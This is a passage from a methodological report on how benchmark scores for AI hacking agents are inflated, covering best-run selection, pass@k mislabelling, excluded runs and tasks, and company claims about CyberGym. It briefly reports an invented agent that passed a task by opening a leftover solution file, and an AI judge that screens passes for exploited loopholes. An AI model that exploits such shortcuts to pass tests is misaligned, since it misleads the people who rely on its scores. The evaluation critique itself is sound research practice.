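The last column uses the noise estimated for Codex with GPT-5 on XBOW, which is more typical than the noisiest possible case, an even chance on every task. Still, 3.7 points would be enough to make one of two equally good agents look better than the other.

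Reporting the best run is different from reporting pass@5. The agent in the example would solve about 97% of the tasks at least once in five runs, and a reader might well find that figure suspicious. The 59% is harder to question because the agent did achieve it in a single run, and a reader can't tell that the run was lucky without seeing the four unreported ones.

Selection can inflate a score even when no one hides a run. If five teams each run the same agent once and later papers cite the highest score, those papers are reporting the best of five runs. The remedy is to rerun the highest-scoring configuration and report only the new runs, since the luck that raised the old score won't carry over.

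### Reporting two attempts as one

On XBOW, Codex with GPT-5 has a pass@1 of 67.3% and a pass@2 of 77.9%. Reporting the pass@2 score as if it were pass@1 would raise the baseline by 10.6 points. MAPTA led Codex by 9.6 points, so the mislabelled score would make MAPTA look slightly worse than a plain agent.

CyberGym's public leaderboard makes this mistake easy. It lists the number of trials beside each success rate, and Wang and colleagues count a task as solved if any trial succeeds. An entry with several trials is therefore a pass@k score, and copying only the percentage hides this.

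Combining different agents has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues ran four agents on GPT-4.1, and the best solved 9.4% of CyberGym, while the four together solved 18.4%. A system that runs many agents on the same problem can benefit in the same way, and the benefit is real if the user can check which answer works. But several plain agents with the same total budget would be a fairer control than one plain agent with one attempt.

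### Leaving out runs and tasks

A post on the security blog odiesec shows how much a score can depend on its denominator. The author wants to find out whether planting false information in a network slows down AI attackers, and first needed to know how well they do without it. To measure this, he or she made 50 runs with five models between 17 April and 6 May 2026. The target was GOAD, the simulated company network on which Deng and colleagues tested PentestGPT V2. The agent gained administrator control of the whole network in 18 runs.

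| Runs in the denominator | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50 | 36.0% |
| Proper attempts that didn't crash | 29 | 62.1% |
| Runs the author had graded | 20 | 90.0% |

The post reports the first two rates, and the third can be calculated from its counts. In the 36%, setup failures, service outages and short trial runs are counted as failed break-ins. The 62.1% is a better measure of ability, because a run that crashed before reaching the network is not evidence of how well the agent can hack. The 90% is misleading, because many of the ungraded runs were unlikely to have succeeded.

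Even the 62.1% depends on judgment calls. It seems to exclude one run in which Claude refused the task on safety grounds, which was grouped with service failures. A refusal is the model's own behaviour, so there is a good case for counting it as a failure, which would give 18 out of 30, or 60%. On the other hand, at least nine of the 29 runs were ungraded and counted as failures, so the true rate may be higher. A team can avoid most of these problems by deciding what to exclude before it sees the results, excluding only failures that the agent couldn't have caused, and publishing the rates with and without the exclusions.

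Leaving out tasks can have an even larger effect. A random subset usually gives a fairly similar score to the full benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of all CyberGym tasks and 17.7% of the 300-task random subset. But it solved 55.3% of the tasks whose reference solution is shorter than ten bytes, so a team that chose those tasks for a quick trial would get about three times the full-benchmark score.

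The amount of help an agent gets also changes the task, and therefore which skills a CyberGym score measures. With GPT-4.1, one agent solved 3.5% of CyberGym when it got only the code, 9.4% when it also got a description of the vulnerability, and 17.1% when it got the crash details and the official patch as well.

### When the first score is too low

Calling a provisional result a baseline too early can also make a model look worse than it is. On the 300-task subset, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. If a new scaffold scored 20% with GPT-5 at high reasoning, its developers could claim a 12-point gain over the lower figure, even though the existing scaffold scored higher at the same setting.

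Another early score, 2.5% for o4-mini, was low partly because the model often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. Wang and colleagues explain both problems in their paper, but a table that copies only the 7.7% and the 2.5% makes the models look almost incapable of the work.

Sahu and Pandey (2026) withdrew a claim of this kind in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*. They study how to repair faults in a computer-use agent, a model that operates software from screenshots by clicking and typing. On a copy of the job site Indeed, their agent wrongly treated a filter for remote jobs as already on, and so never clicked it. In an earlier draft, they reported that training had produced the right click in 0 of 14 cases and concluded that training couldn't fix the problem.

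The version published in July 2026 reports five training runs with different random seeds, with each trained agent tested on 21 screenshots from new sessions. The success rate was 0.05 before training and 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76 after the five runs, so training could fix the fault, but not reliably.

Testing the original agent again would not have revealed the mistake. Sahu and Pandey found that a trained agent got almost the same score each time they tested it, and that nearly all the variation came from the training process, including the choice of training examples. By the usual 3/n rule, 0 out of 14 suggests a true rate below about 20%, but that limit applied only to the agent they had tested, not to the training method. Researchers need to rerun a finished agent to support a claim about it, and to repeat the training if the claim is about the method. The range from 0.00 to 0.86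 therefore doesn't measure how much a finished hacking agent varies from run to run.

Corrections also lowered some results that had been too high. For a different fault, the success rate was 0.40 in one training run scored on the screenshots used for training, but averaged 0.14 across five runs scored on new screenshots.

### Company scores on CyberGym Level 1

In CyberGym's main task, Level 1, the agent gets the description but not the crash details or the patch. The best scores rose from about 20% in mid-2025 to over 90% a year later. Several of the highest scores came from companies that sell security products and credit much of the improvement to their own systems. These companies chose the comparisons and mostly ran the tests themselves, so their announcements are best treated as claims.

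In 2025, depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* announced a score of about 53%, compared with about 28% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company called this a 90% improvement. Its post is unusually open about what changed along the way. These are its approximate scores on the 50 tasks it used for development:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
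| Simple agent, GPT-5 | 30% |
| With an explanation of how the test program works | 38% |
| With tools to edit and recompile the target program | 41% |
| With a separate agent to trace data through the program | 48% |
| With further agents for small subtasks | 51% |

The 90% figure combines all these changes. Switching models added 8 points, and telling the agent how the test program worked added another 8. The original agent had often tried an input, seen no crash and concluded that the test program was broken. The explanation removes that obstacle without giving the agent any security knowledge, so a fair plain agent on GPT-5 should probably have had it too. Compared with such an agent, the additional tools and agents added about 13 points, roughly half of the 25 in the headline. The smaller steps are uncertain because each task is worth two points.

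The final test excluded the 50 development tasks, which is good practice. It also excluded about 130 tasks in a different format, leaving roughly 1,320. Counting those 130 as failures would still give a score of about 48%, so excluding them explains little of the gain. The post does not give the number of runs. A footnote says the score isn't directly comparable with those of more generic agents, because the company built its system specifically for CyberGym.

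The 28% went out of date shortly after depthfirst's evaluation, when Anthropic reported 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Depthfirst added this result to its post and argued that the gains from better models and better systems add to each other. That may be true, but depthfirst did not report running its system on Opus 4.5.

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* announced a score of 88.45% for MDASH, about five points above the next leaderboard entry, Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1%. Tech Jacks Solutions describes the Mythos result as a single attempt at all 1,507 tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* calls the comparison misleading because Microsoft set a whole framework against individual models, which would probably also do better in a similar framework. In Microsoft's favour, MDASH used only generally available models. If those were weaker than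 Mythos, the framework may have contributed more than five points. Testing a plain agent on the same models could have shown how much the framework contributed.

Microsoft also found that 82% of the failures in which MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code involved a vague description that named no function or file. Some of the failures that remain among top-scoring agents may therefore reflect the tasks more than the agents, which matters when comparing their scores.

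The July announcement is the clearest example of a score that should be reported with its conditions. Microsoft reported 95.95% after adding a new security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to MDASH. A chart placed this score beside scores of 83.2% to 85.6% for four other models. A clarification dated 13 August in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) gives three scores for what appears to be the same system, one for each scoring rule. Under the "any-crash" rule, any input that crashes the program counts. Under the "target" rule, at least one of the agent's inputs has to trigger the known vulnerability. Under the "final-submission" rule, which CyberGym introduced in July, the agent has to choose a single input.

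| Version of MDASH | Any crash | Target | Final submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | not given | 88.4% | not given |
| June 2026 | 96.55% | not given | not given |
| July 2026, with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 95.95% | 90.4% | 86.3% |

I put the May score under the target rule because the leaderboard usually used that rule at the time. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft's model card says the new configuration raised the score from 88.4% to 95.95%. If the May score did use the target rule, that comparison mixes two rules, and the like-for-like gain is 2 points, not 7.5. Under the any-crash rule, the score fell by 0.6 points between June and July, a change small enough to be chance.

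These figures fit Microsoft's more modest claim that the new configuration performs about as well as its best existing one at half the cost. But The Hacker News reports that the company did not disclose the token use or number of calls behind that saving, so outsiders can't check it.

The lead over Mythos also shrinks, from about 13 points under the any-crash rule to 7 under the target rule. The 7-point figure is probably fairer, since Anthropic reported the Mythos score in April and couldn't have used the final-submission rule. The comparison is still between a system of many agents and a single model.

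Other companies' claims raise similar questions. In late July, the leaderboard listed Wiz's *Atlas* first with 90.9%, half a point above MDASH's later target score. On 1,507 tasks, the standard error of a single run is about 0.8 points for scores near 90%, so the two scores are practically equal even if both companies followed the same rules. Tencent (2026) attributes a 15.3-point gap between two results partly to its system design. The gap measures the effect of that design only if the weaker result comes from a matched control that had a fair chance to perform well.

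*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, argues that the setting is now saturated and that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. It also blames some failures on faults in the tasks. Although depthfirst competes with the companies at the top, Ding and Wu's count of inconsistent tasks supports its argument.

A leaderboard can make its entries easier to compare. The submission command for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, runs each task five times. The leaderboard shows an error margin for each score and can be filtered to show only verified entries. Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 leads Claude Code with Claude 5 Fable by 83.4% to 83.1%, but each score has a margin of about two points, so the order is weak evidence of which agent is better.

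### Three labels for one agent

A team can publish an early result without overstating it if the label shows how much the result has been checked. The three labels below are this report's own proposal, not an established standard.

| Label | Evidence needed | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Single observation | One run, with all attempted tasks and known problems reported | Showing what an agent did once, planning further runs |
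| Candidate baseline | At least two runs on the same committed benchmark state, a full record, obvious scaffold faults fixed | Provisional comparisons |
| Baseline | Audited passes, a comparison with other plain agents, enough runs for the claim, an independent rerun or review | Judging new systems under the same conditions |

In August, a team runs Whisk, the invented agent from the BakeryCTF record, once on all 50 tasks with internet access. The result is a single observation: "33 of 50 tasks passed in one run, four tasks did not start, passes not audited." Dropping the four broken tasks would raise the score from 66% to 72%, but nobody knows yet whether Whisk would have solved them.

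The team then fixes a scaffold fault that cut off long outputs. It makes the two runs in the record without internet access, on the 48 tasks that work after its repairs. Whisk solves 29 of them in one run and 31 in the other. This result is now a candidate baseline, and other teams can use it as long as they call it a candidate and state the conditions.

Twelve tasks had different results in the two runs, so the estimated noise is about 5 points per run. The team reads all 60 passing transcripts and finds that Whisk opened a leftover solution file on task 22 both times. The team deletes the file, saves the result as a new version of the benchmark and runs Whisk three more times. Whisk solves 28, 30 and 29 tasks, an average of 60.4%, and a second audit finds no shortcuts.

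The team also tries Ladle, another plain agent, with the same model and limits. Ladle solves 23 and 25 tasks, so Whisk remains the stronger control. Doubling Whisk's token budget adds only one task. An outside group follows the record and gets 27 and 31 tasks. The team can now call 60.4% a baseline for scaffolds that use the same model, benchmark version and limits.

Calling the score a baseline doesn't make it precise enough for every comparison. With three runs on each side and 5 points of noise, the team could reliably detect a new scaffold's lead only if the true lead were about 12 points or more.

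The odiesec post takes a similar approach without using these labels. Its 50 early runs covered five versions of the prompt and configuration, with success rates from 14.3% to 80.0%, so their average doesn't describe any one set-up. The post sensibly plans to add 15 to 20 runs under the fifth version, with a balanced mix of models, and to combine them with that version's existing 14 as the real baseline. But with about 30 runs for the baseline and 30 with deception, the study could reliably detect only a drop of about 35 percentage points or more from a success rate near 62%. A smaller effect might still show up in the time or number of steps an attack takes.

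People may drop the word "candidate" as easily as they dropped "any crash" from Microsoft's score. The label helps only if the team includes it every time it reports the score, along with the scoring rule and the number of runs. The label is at least short enough for later authors to copy.

A score can also stop being a baseline. If someone finds that BakeryCTF's grader accepts a wrong flag, Whisk's score becomes a candidate again until the team has regraded the transcripts or repeated the runs. If another plain agent solves 35 tasks with the same model and limits, Whisk's score is still correct, but the new agent becomes the control once it has passed the same checks. If the provider retires the model and nobody can run it any more, the score becomes a historical reference.

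Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* says that an AI judge will read every passing attempt in a submission for signs that the agent exploited a loophole. Submitters can challenge its findings, and the team also relies on users to report cheating in older entries. If checks like these change a score's status, the benchmark should keep the old score visible and give the reason for the change, so that anyone who has cited it can tell whether their comparison still holds.
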